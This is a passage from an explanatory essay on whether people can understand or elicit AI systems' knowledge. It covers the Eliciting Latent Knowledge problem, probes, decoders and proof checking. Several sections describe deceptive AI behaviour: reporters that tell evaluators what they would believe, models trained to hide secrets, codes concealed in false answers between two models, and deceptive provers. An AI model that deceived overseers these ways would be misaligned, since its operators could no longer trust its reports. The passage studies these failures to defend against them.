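In this sense chess tables do have short descriptions. Lichess' *Op1* announces a table that takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 trillion bytes) and covers only 1.3 percent of the legal eight-piece positions. The rules of chess and the backward calculation determine every entry, and they take up very little space by comparison. But a player can't use that description, because she could never run the calculation. She needs a rule that is both short and quick to apply.

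If there is a limit on how long a rule may take to apply, a computer could in principle answer the question by trying every rule up to a given length. In practice there are too many rules to try. About 10⁶⁰ rules are just 200 bits long, which is about the length of 25 typed characters.

The length of a rule also depends on what the player already knows. "Never separate king and rook" takes only five words because the player knows the pieces and can tell when they are close enough. A player with a new concept might be able to state a short rule for one of the long endings that would take volumes to explain in today's vocabulary.

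### Could a system's concepts be untranslatable?

Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone could think in concepts that others could never express. Donald Davidson's 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* argues that the idea of a wholly untranslatable scheme of concepts makes no sense:

1. Having a conceptual scheme goes together with having a language, and two languages express different schemes only if speakers cannot translate one into the other.
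2. To recognize a language we could not translate at all, we would need some sign that it is a language which does not depend on translating it.
3. The best candidate is that its sentences fit the facts, which amounts to saying that they are largely true.
4. We have no grasp of what makes a foreign sentence true unless we can state, in our own language, what it says.
5. So we cannot make sense of a language that is largely true and wholly untranslatable.

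A system that outperforms experts seems to challenge the fourth step, because we can measure its success without translating anything. Davidson's defenders can answer that success shows skill rather than a set of concepts, since Thompson's table wins without having any concepts.

Measuring success also takes some translation. We can score AlphaZero only because its outputs are moves on a board we understand, and a forecaster only because its probabilities concern events we can describe. A system with a measured performance advantage is therefore never wholly untranslatable, though we may be unable to translate what happens between its inputs and outputs.

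Davidson was also skeptical of partial differences in concepts. He argued that we can interpret others only by assuming they are mostly right by our standards, and that nothing then clearly separates a different concept from a different belief. For example, we could explain KataGo's trouble with rings by saying that it has an unfamiliar concept of a safe group, or that it has the usual concept and is mistaken about rings. An operator can often leave this undecided, because either way she needs to know when the system goes wrong.

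Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that translation often partly fails. In a 1983 paper, *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, he limited this claim to small groups of terms that people learn together. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance they called phlogiston. No modern word can replace "phlogiston" throughout their writings, because its meaning depends on other terms, such as "principle", that chemists no longer use in the same way. Most of the old vocabulary has kept its meaning, so later chemists can compare the two theories, and a historian can learn to use the old terms correctly. Kuhn concluded that learning a language is different from translating it into one's own.

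Kuhn's account suggests that there may be an ontology mismatch between an AI system and its operators, meaning that the system divides up the world differently and some of its categories have no direct translation. Operators could still learn those categories, as the historian does, and could judge the system by results that have the same description in both sets of categories.

Thomas Nagel argued against Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some truths may be permanently beyond us:

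1. Some people never develop beyond the understanding of a nine-year-old and cannot grasp general relativity.
2. If everyone were like that, general relativity would still be true, although nobody could conceive of it.
3. Other beings might stand to us as we stand to those people.
4. So there may be truths that no human could conceive of.

The argument establishes that such knowledge is possible, but it does not help anyone recognize a case of it. One objection is that ordinary adults have writing and mathematics, which may let them build up to any idea in small enough steps. If Nagel is right, we could tell from a system's results that it knows something without ever being able to learn what it knows.

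Colin McGinn applied the idea to a particular problem in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never reach it, as a rat's cannot reach some things that a monkey can grasp. He then argues:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
2. Introspection gives us concepts of consciousness but not of that property.
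3. Observing the brain gives us only physical concepts, and so do inferences from what we observe.
4. So the property is real but closed to us.

The third step is doubtful, because physicists have often introduced concepts, such as quantum spin, that differ greatly from anything they observe. If McGinn is right about consciousness or anything else, a system might outperform us by using a property we cannot form a concept of, and every attempt to teach it to us would fail. But teaching would also fail if the knowledge were merely too long to learn or impossible to summarize, so failure would not show that McGinn is right.

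### Do capable learners end up with the same concepts?

The possibility that Nagel and McGinn describe would matter less if capable learners tended to arrive at the same concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They suggest this happens because the networks are all modeling the same world.

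Suppose researchers have 1,000 photographs with captions. They run the photographs through a vision network and the captions through a language model. For each item, they make one list per model of the ten other items whose representations are closest to its own, and count how many items appear on both lists. If the models are unrelated, the expected overlap is 10/999, or about 1 percent. Other measures, called global, compare the whole arrangement of the 1,000 items at once.

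*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that global measures of similarity can be misleading. Even when two sets of representations are unrelated, the score rises with the number of values in each representation. With 1,000 items and 1,000 random values for each, a widely used global measure called CKA would be about 0.5 instead of 0. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck. Large networks could therefore seem to converge merely because they are large.

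Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the items so that captions no longer matched photographs, rerunning the comparison each time, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match.

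Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for picking the best layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the representations converge to.

Networks that represent the same things as similar may still reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that their similarity was concentrated in the processing of the input. It was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. On CKA, a measure of how similar two networks' representations are, models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. Untrained models have learned no concepts, so a high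 score can come from a shared design and shared inputs.

Operators need to know whether machines arrive at human concepts on their own. Language models are poor evidence because they learn from text that people wrote. AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned without human games. Its network contains many human chess concepts, but also many patterns that McGrath and colleagues could not explain. So a system may share most of its operators' concepts and still owe its advantage to concepts they lack.

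### Which kinds have occurred

The only clear cases so far are explanations that are too long for a person to follow. The 262-move win is correct, and a computer can list every reply that proves it, but nobody can take in the proof. This is true of every form of the proof that anyone has found, though a shorter one may exist.

The most likely reason AlphaZero's bishop maneuver is hard to describe is that people lack a word for it. Its discoverers could only partly describe it, and grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of its concepts. But the study with grandmasters was too small to settle the question.

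Some networks' knowledge plausibly consists of small adjustments with no short summary. This is hard to establish, because a researcher who fails to find a summary may have been using the wrong vocabulary. No system has yet been shown to have a concept that humans could never acquire. The unexplained successes so far could all be due to reasons that take too long to state, small adjustments, or concepts that humans could learn but have no word for yet.

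## Can a system be trained to report what its operators cannot check?

An operator could use a system's knowledge without understanding it, if the system truthfully answered the questions she does understand. She doesn't need to understand how a program predicts a burglary to understand its answer to "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The hard part is training a system to answer truthfully when nobody can check the answer. Li and colleagues could train models to describe their own computations because they had measurements to grade the descriptions against, but often no such measurements exist.

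### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem. "Latent" knowledge here means knowledge hidden from the person who asks. The report's example is a diamond in a vault with so much machinery that only an AI system can operate it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes recent pictures from the vault's camera and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterward. The system tests many sequences with the predictor, then carries out one whose predicted video people would rate as good.

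Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge them by the video. A sequence that stops a thief looks good, but so does one that ends with a perfect fake on the pedestal, or with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the predictor must somehow take account of the fake or the picture, so the system contains information that the video doesn't show. The owner could install more cameras, but the search might then find a sequence that looks good on all of them, and she would have to keep adding more.

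Christiano and colleagues would rather add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal representations and answers questions about what is happening. To train it, people let a weak AI operate the vault, so that they can tell what happened from the video and the actions. They answer questions about each case, and the training procedure adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. Christiano and colleagues hope the reporter will still answer truthfully in cases that people can't judge.

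### Two reporters with the same score

Two very different reporters would match those answers perfectly. The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. For a question Y, they answer as follows:

translator: the y with the highest P_system(Y = y | everything the predictor has worked out)

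simulator: the y with the highest P_human(Y = y | video, actions)

P_system is the probability according to the system's model of the world, and P_human is the probability according to the person's. This is how they answer the question whether the diamond is in the vault:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
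| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the lens and takes it | Hand, then darkness | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, so the training data can include them. Anyone who labeled the last case by watching the video would write "yes."

If all the labels are correct, the translator and the simulator both get a perfect score, but errors in the labels favor the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 20 wrong in a predictable way, because they overlook thefts in dim light. The simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels and the translator reproduces only 9,980, so training pushes the reporter toward simulation.

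Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. An evaluator, which may be a person, rewards answers that agree with its best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, and no method that judges only the system's behavior can rule this out. For example, a program trained on an engineer's correct labels might learn to predict whether code works, or whether the engineer would think it works. These predictions differ only when the code has bugs too subtle for her to notice.

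The theorem shows that such training can't guarantee honesty. It doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, since that depends on which reporter a real training run finds first. It also doesn't rule out methods that favor one reporter over another based on how each works internally.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues examined remedies through a two-player game. One player proposes a training method, and the other tries to describe a plausible system for which the method would produce the wrong reporter. One such system is enough to reject the method, because the researchers want a method that succeeds however the system works internally.

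Some remedies improve the training data. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool the people watching, and then answer the questions. She knows which software flaw she used to hack the camera, so her answers would expose a reporter that simulates the viewers. But they would not expose a reporter that simulates someone who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics no human knows.

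AI assistants could therefore teach people the missing physics. Even if the assistants were perfectly honest, this might take far more computing power than training the vault's system did. Christiano and colleagues compare a program that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why, and the second could take much more computing power to train. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that the available computing power allows, and the system would still know more than that person.

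Other remedies leave the data alone and penalize features that the simulator should have and the translator should lack:

- Complexity. The simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only needs to know how the predictor represents each human concept. A penalty on size should favor the translator. But the simulator's size depends on people, whereas the translator's grows with the predictor, so with a large enough predictor the translator is the bigger of the two.
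- Computing time. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason through the scene again as a person would. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy for a simulated person. Harder questions may not restore it, because some of them, such as what an encrypted message says, would defeat both reporters.
- Dependence on the final picture. The predictor can work out that a theft occurs before it works out what the camera will show, so a reporter that waits for the picture is suspect. But a thief may rig the camera first and steal the diamond later. Once he has rigged it, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, while its actual fate is still open. A reporter in a hurry will then give the answer people would believe.
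- Inconsistency. People could compare answers across many cases. If two robberies are nearly identical and the reporter mentions only the one that is visible on camera, it is probably simulating. But a reporter could learn to tell stories that pass every comparison people know how to make.

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000 for overcoming all the counterexamples published by then. One winning proposal is based on a series of robberies in which a thief puts a false picture in front of the camera, faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The translator's answers hardly change across the series, but the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe," so a penalty on sudden switches should expose the simulator. The counterexample is a predictor that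 stores its view of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning, so the translator would switch suddenly too.

Another group of winning proposals rewarded the reporter if a second AI could use its answers, for instance to guess the predictor's internal numbers. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by hiding a code in its answers. For example, if people can't tell what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can hide the code in false claims about it, and the second AI can learn to read them.

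These counterexamples are imagined systems, so they show that a remedy could fail but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues say their case against consistency checks is far from conclusive, and they found penalties on computing time promising. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

### When the system has no concept of a diamond

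So far the translator has been easy to describe because the predictor was assumed to represent the diamond in some recognizable way. Suppose the predictor instead keeps track of what is at every point in space. The translator can then search those points for the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault. An ontology mismatch, in which the predictor's concepts don't correspond to human ones, could rule out any direct translation of this kind.

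This defeats one more way of improving the data, which is to search for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. People would adopt that change and use it to answer the questions, instead of waiting to discover the missing science. But the model that predicts best may contain nothing that stands for a diamond, so people who adopted it could predict the video perfectly and still not know how to answer.

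Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't define precisely what the translator should compute or show that a translation always exists. They expect one because both models predict well by corresponding to the same reality, so it should be possible to get from one to the other through the facts. Friedl and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the system and its developers use the same set of variables. They write that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that matches nothing in the system's model.

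For this reason Christiano and colleagues seek true answers only to questions that people already understand, and only where the answer would be clear to anyone who knew the facts. Suppose a system represents the world as physical fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the one she sat on a minute ago. It should say yes if nothing has happened to the chair, but not if somebody has swapped it for an identical one. By contrast, people who think bad air causes flu might ask whether there was bad air at a party. That question has no clear answer, so Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong reply as a failure.

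They think this may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can settle the harder questions later. If it is ever unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. They acknowledge that this argument leaves one gap, since people's judgment could go astray over time without anything looking obviously wrong to them.

The narrower aim leaves out most knowledge that only the machine has. A reporter that achieved it would not teach a grandmaster AlphaZero's unnamed bishop concept. It might help the surgeon considering a knee replacement, because "Does the pain come from this joint?" is a question she understands but can't easily check. But a reporter can only pass on what the system has learned, and a network trained to predict pain scores may never have learned where the pain comes from.

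### Planting facts and trying to recover them

To test how well a method recovers a system's hidden knowledge, researchers must already know what that knowledge is, so they put it there through training. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes 96 language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question and to answer correctly otherwise. The researchers then trained probes to read the correct answer from the models' internal representations.

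The probes usually found the right answer in the model's internal representations, especially in the middle layers, even when the model gave the wrong one. AUC measures how well true answers can be told from false ones, and the AUC of a model's own output is much lower when Bob is mentioned. The best probe made up 89 percent of that difference, and 75 percent on questions harder than those it was trained on.

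Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One kind of model hinted at a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third tailored its answers to the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret with the help of various methods.

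Some methods that used only the models' inputs and outputs let the auditor identify the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. Methods that examined internal representations also helped, but less. Applying the same methods to the original models, which had no secret, gave the auditor little or no help, so the successes must have come mainly from the planted knowledge. The auditor's task was easy, though, because it knew what kind of secret to look for, had a 50 percent chance of guessing the gender, and got five guesses at the instruction.

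Almost every method failed when the auditor asked for the secret word directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the word internally, so there is often nothing for these methods to detect. An operator who wants to know what a system has concluded about a patient should therefore examine its internal representations while it works on that patient's case.

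### Decoders that turn internal numbers into text

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. In 2025 researchers began to build general decoders, language models that take another model's internal numbers and answer any question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by further training a copy of the model they wanted to examine. They put a placeholder word in the copy's prompt and, at an early layer, changed the copy's numbers h for that word to

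h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is a list of numbers from the model under examination. The scaling gives v the same length as h, so that neither drowns out the other. The prompt then continues with a question in plain English.

The copy learned from about a million examples, in which it had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, say whether a review was positive, or guess the words just before or after the ones that produced the numbers. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on the secret-keeping models, although its training had included no numbers from any such model. It named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On the encoded instruction, it scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for the earlier method.

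All the training answers could be worked out from a text that a person could read. The decoder could therefore have learned to be a human simulator, guessing the text from the numbers and then saying what a reader would conclude. It sometimes found the secret word, which appeared nowhere in the text, and this is evidence that it does more than simulate a reader, but it missed the word about four times in five.

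A wrong answer from such a decoder looks like a right one, because both come as plain text "with no sign of certainty" (*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, 2026). The decoder's failure to mention a concept is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the numbers and whether the decoder can put it into words.

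Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed a decoder that needs no questions with known answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how it works. One language model, the verbalizer, turns a list of internal numbers h into a short English text. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. After a first stage in which they learn from explanations written by another language model, the two train together to minimize the average of

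1 − cos(ĥ, h)

where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the loss is smallest when the text has preserved what was in h. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English in place of a list of features.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions were readable and informative for three of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They also contained false statements about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make these less frequent. This is unsurprising, because training rewards any text the reconstructor can use, whether or not it is true. Winners of the Alignment Research Center's prize had proposed much the same reward, and the Center's counterexample applies here too. Two models trained together can settle on a code in which a sentence that is false in English may still encode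 the right numbers.

### Why planted facts may be easier to find

The numbers above may overstate how well these methods would recover knowledge that no human has, partly because planting a fact can leave unusual traces. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model without mixing in ordinary conversations. The secret then affected the models' internal representations so strongly that methods for reading them looked unrealistically good. The published version corrects this, but each secret still comes from a single short round of training. Cywiński and colleagues expect that knowledge acquired more naturally could be more spread out and harder to find.

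The planted facts also involved concepts people already have words for, such as "gold" or "female." A language model trained on human writing already represents these concepts, so a decoder only has to connect numbers with words that both models have learned. This is close to the narrow aim and gives little evidence about how a decoder would handle a concept like AlphaZero's bishop maneuver.

The most serious difficulty is that every experiment so far has used questions with known answers. On these questions, a probe that tracks what a well-informed person would say does as well as one that tracks what is true, because well-informed people know the answers. The two probes give different answers only where the experts are wrong, and researchers usually don't have the correct answers to check those cases.

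Researchers could get around this by using chess endings, because a table gives the correct result even where experts were wrong, as they were about rook and bishop against two knights. They could train a reporter on a strong chess network, using only positions that masters judge correctly, labelled with the verdicts masters would give. They could then ask it about the rook and bishop ending. If the network had learned that White wins, a reporter that translated the network's knowledge would say so, while one that simulated the old experts would call the position a draw.

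### Training for solutions that people can check

Developers can also train a system to write its answers in a form people can check, which avoids having to trust a reporter. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested this on grade-school math problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was right. A larger model earned rewards in an honest role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a deceptive role for wrong solutions that fooled it. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure judged the honest solutions more accurately as training went on, but they became worse at spotting the deceptive ones.

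This made the model less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid it by using two models. They train a solver only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A second model learns to rewrite the solver's solution so that a weaker system can check it, while keeping the same answer. Their analysis shows that this training ideally produces a rewriter whose output is both checkable and faithful to the solver's written solution, which may differ from how the solver arrived at its answer.

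Legible solutions help most when a problem is hard to solve and easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues also needed known answers to train their models, and they left cases with few or none to future work. In the vault, a system could write out step by step why the diamond is safe, but one step would be that nobody has tampered with the camera, and the owner can't check that by watching the video.

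## What can replace understanding when the reasons cannot be stated?

An operator who can neither follow a system's reasons nor trust what it reports about them still has to decide whether to act on its answers. In place of understanding, she can check each answer, rely on the system's record in tests, work from a simpler model that approximates the system, or refuse to use any system that people can't follow.

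### Proofs that a computer checks

Checking works best in mathematics, where by late 2026 AI systems were producing proofs faster than anyone could read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, most of them written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. It describes 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

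Leech and colleagues count complete proofs in Lean for 42 percent of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The idea behind it goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition of a proof as a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ, where each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". Checking such a list takes no insight, so a program can do it regardless of who wrote the list or whether anyone understands it.

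Proofs written in prose have to be checked by experts, which the research group Epoch AI calls extremely labor intensive. Experts also miss errors. When the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Within days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and revised fourteen.

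A computer can also check proofs that no person could read through. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

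### What the checker leaves to people

A proof checker guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a formalization mistakenly counted every odd number as prime, the formal statement would be trivial to prove, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The checker would accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be unproven.

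Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Some problems are harder to check than others. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, but its formal statement is only nine lines long, and a mathematician can check it in an afternoon. The statement uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a library that Lean users share, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch.

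Younger fields may have no shared definitions to rely on. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) concerns the length of certain logical proofs, and its author knew of no established library for the subject. Claude therefore wrote the definitions along with the formal proof. A person inspected the definitions, but the paper warns that they are still "a potential source of error."

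Formal statements can also assume part of what a reader thinks they prove. *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n³/2^Ω(√log n) Time* (2026) presents a faster algorithm that agents running on Google's Gemini 4 developed and formalized. The paper discloses that the formal version assumes several results from earlier papers and counts running time by its own method instead of using the usual model of a computer. If one of the earlier results were false, the checker would still accept the proof.

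A proof checker lets people accept an answer without understanding it, but they still have to understand the question. If nobody knew what the zeta function was, nobody could tell whether the nine lines were the right ones. This is a practical reason for the principle, defended by Thomas Koberda in *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), that people should keep enough understanding of important fields to evaluate intellectual work that no human did.

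### Proofs that nobody could read

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the October papers even when they accepted the results. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had yet understood the proof, and almost none of the others had been understood either. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

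Melissa Lee describes a similar reaction in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton found that the papers "vary wildly in quality" and expected checking and digesting those in his field to take months. Nicholas Williams wrote in the same piece that the end goal must always be human understanding.

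The complaint about bad writing is easier to answer, and OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases. Williams's complaint would still apply to a well-written paper whose main idea stayed obscure. Aaronson dismisses the view that AI should not be used on open problems, but he agrees that understanding matters, because mathematicians who grasped the new ideas could use them to do new things. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests changing what the profession rewards. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he argues that a new proof used to be a fair sign that somebody understood something. Since it no longer is, he would also give academic credit for "motivated explanations".

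Stan Letovsky thinks the unreadable proofs may have readable equivalents. For his 1980s doctoral thesis on what it means to understand a program, he wrote a program that searched other programs for familiar patterns and replaced each one with a reference to a named entry in a library. The rewritten program did the same thing in fewer lines, and he hoped it would be easier to follow. Proofs in Lean are closely related to programs, so Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, proposes treating them the same way. He would measure a proof's comprehensibility mainly by its length, without counting definitions and theorems that are already in a shared library. For example, repeating the same 20-line argument in 50 places takes 1,000 lines, but stating it once and citing it 50 times takes only 70.

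Shortening proofs gives programs a definite goal, which a demand for "insight" does not. But a short proof can still explain little. A proof that consists only of an instruction to try all four million cases is very short, and it explains as little as Thompson's chess table. A program that shortens proofs by inventing definitions may also produce definitions that no mathematician knows, which readers must learn before they can follow the proof. Letovsky acknowledges that there may be other criteria besides size.

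Some mathematicians have started to extract the ideas themselves, usually with AI's help. *The Hlawka-Schatten inequality* (2026) used ChatGPT-6 Astra to find the ideas behind a Lean proof and then explained them for human readers. The model also produced a simpler example than the one in the original. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 groups of papers in the October release for lemmas and constructions that could be useful elsewhere.

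### A result that outsiders rebuilt

The fastest progress in understanding has come on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω arithmetic operations, and decades of refinements had brought the best upper bound on the exponent ω down to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof shows that methods this fast exist but does not construct one.

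Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructs them, starting from a trick in OpenAI's paper. Suppose someone needs the products of one polynomial A with m others, P₁ to Pₘ. Pass instead multiplies A by the m − 1 differences Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, where z is the polynomials' variable. He then shifts each result by a power of z and adds them all up:

(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + … = AP₁ − zᵐ⁻¹APₘ

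Everything in between cancels. If m is large enough, the two remaining pieces do not overlap, so Pass can read off AP₁ and then recover the other products one at a time. This gives m products from m − 1 multiplications. The differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which uses up the saving, but Pass fills the empty stretch between the two remaining pieces with part of one more product. Repeating this in many variables multiplies the gain until it yields a recipe for matrices. It has no practical use because it saves work only on impossibly large matrices.

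Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, simplified the original argument and extended it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They define a quantity V(a) that measures, roughly, how much matrix multiplication one can get out of multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each. Most of the paper goes into proving that

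a^(4/3) ≤ V(a) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω)

For large a, the left side can stay below the right only if 4/3 is at most 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4. Doğan and colleagues also checked their proof in Lean. They list seven other works that had simplified, extended or re-proved the result by November 9.

So people understood this proof within weeks, and had a correct result to work with in the meantime. But the problem is famous, and few of the October results will attract eight teams.

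Checking is also far less useful to most operators than to mathematicians. It requires a way to recognize a wrong answer without knowing how the system found it. A chess player can play through a line, and a programmer can run tests, though tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A doctor who is told that a patient will deteriorate can't check the prediction until the outcome is known.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

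When nobody can check an answer in time, an operator can still ask how often the system has been right. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* by comparing AI systems with medicines:

1. Doctors prescribe treatments without knowing how they work. Aspirin had been on sale for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder.
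2. What justifies these treatments is evidence that patients do better with them.
3. Medical explanations are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible mechanism is a poor substitute for that evidence.
4. Where knowledge of causes is this weak, preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one would harm patients and gain little.

Heart drugs provide an example of the third step. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. In a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

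Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, leads to a similar conclusion. In a 1979 essay, *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer need not know how the process works, just as people can trust their eyes without knowing any optics. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) apply this to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* People can gather evidence that a system is reliable without seeing inside it, by testing it against known answers, checking that its results hold up when details vary, and reviewing its history of successes and failures. Durán and Jongsma add that a doctor may be justified in believing an output but not in acting on it.

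Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, extend the argument before arguing against it. A general practitioner who can't interpret a brain scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist who can. If a system is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than the specialist, then by the same reasoning the specialist should adopt the system's opinion.

### Where a good record misleads

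A system's track record describes its performance under the conditions in which it was tested. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a diagnostic program receives different images when a hospital buys a new scanner, and its maker may change the program with an update. If the program relied on a shortcut, its record could suddenly become useless. Reliabilists have long faced a version of this difficulty, called the generality problem. Any belief comes from many processes at once, and they may not be equally reliable. Suppose a program is right about 95 percent of all X-rays but only 70 percent of those from portable machines. The operator should use the lower figure for a patient whose X-ray came from a portable machine, but she can do so only if someone has counted those cases separately.

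The comparison with medicines also assumes that the evidence is equally good. Drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug, but many studies of diagnostic programs measure only whether the program agrees with diagnoses already on file, which does not show that using it helps anyone. London's argument applies to systems that have passed a test suited to their actual use, and he calls for such tests.

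Rare failures are another problem, and the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose a system has handled n independent cases without a disastrous error. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 flawless cases, a system's true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. The system would need about three million flawless cases to show that the rate is below one in a million. Even that record would not show how well the system would hold up against an opponent who searches for a weakness, as KataGo's attackers did.

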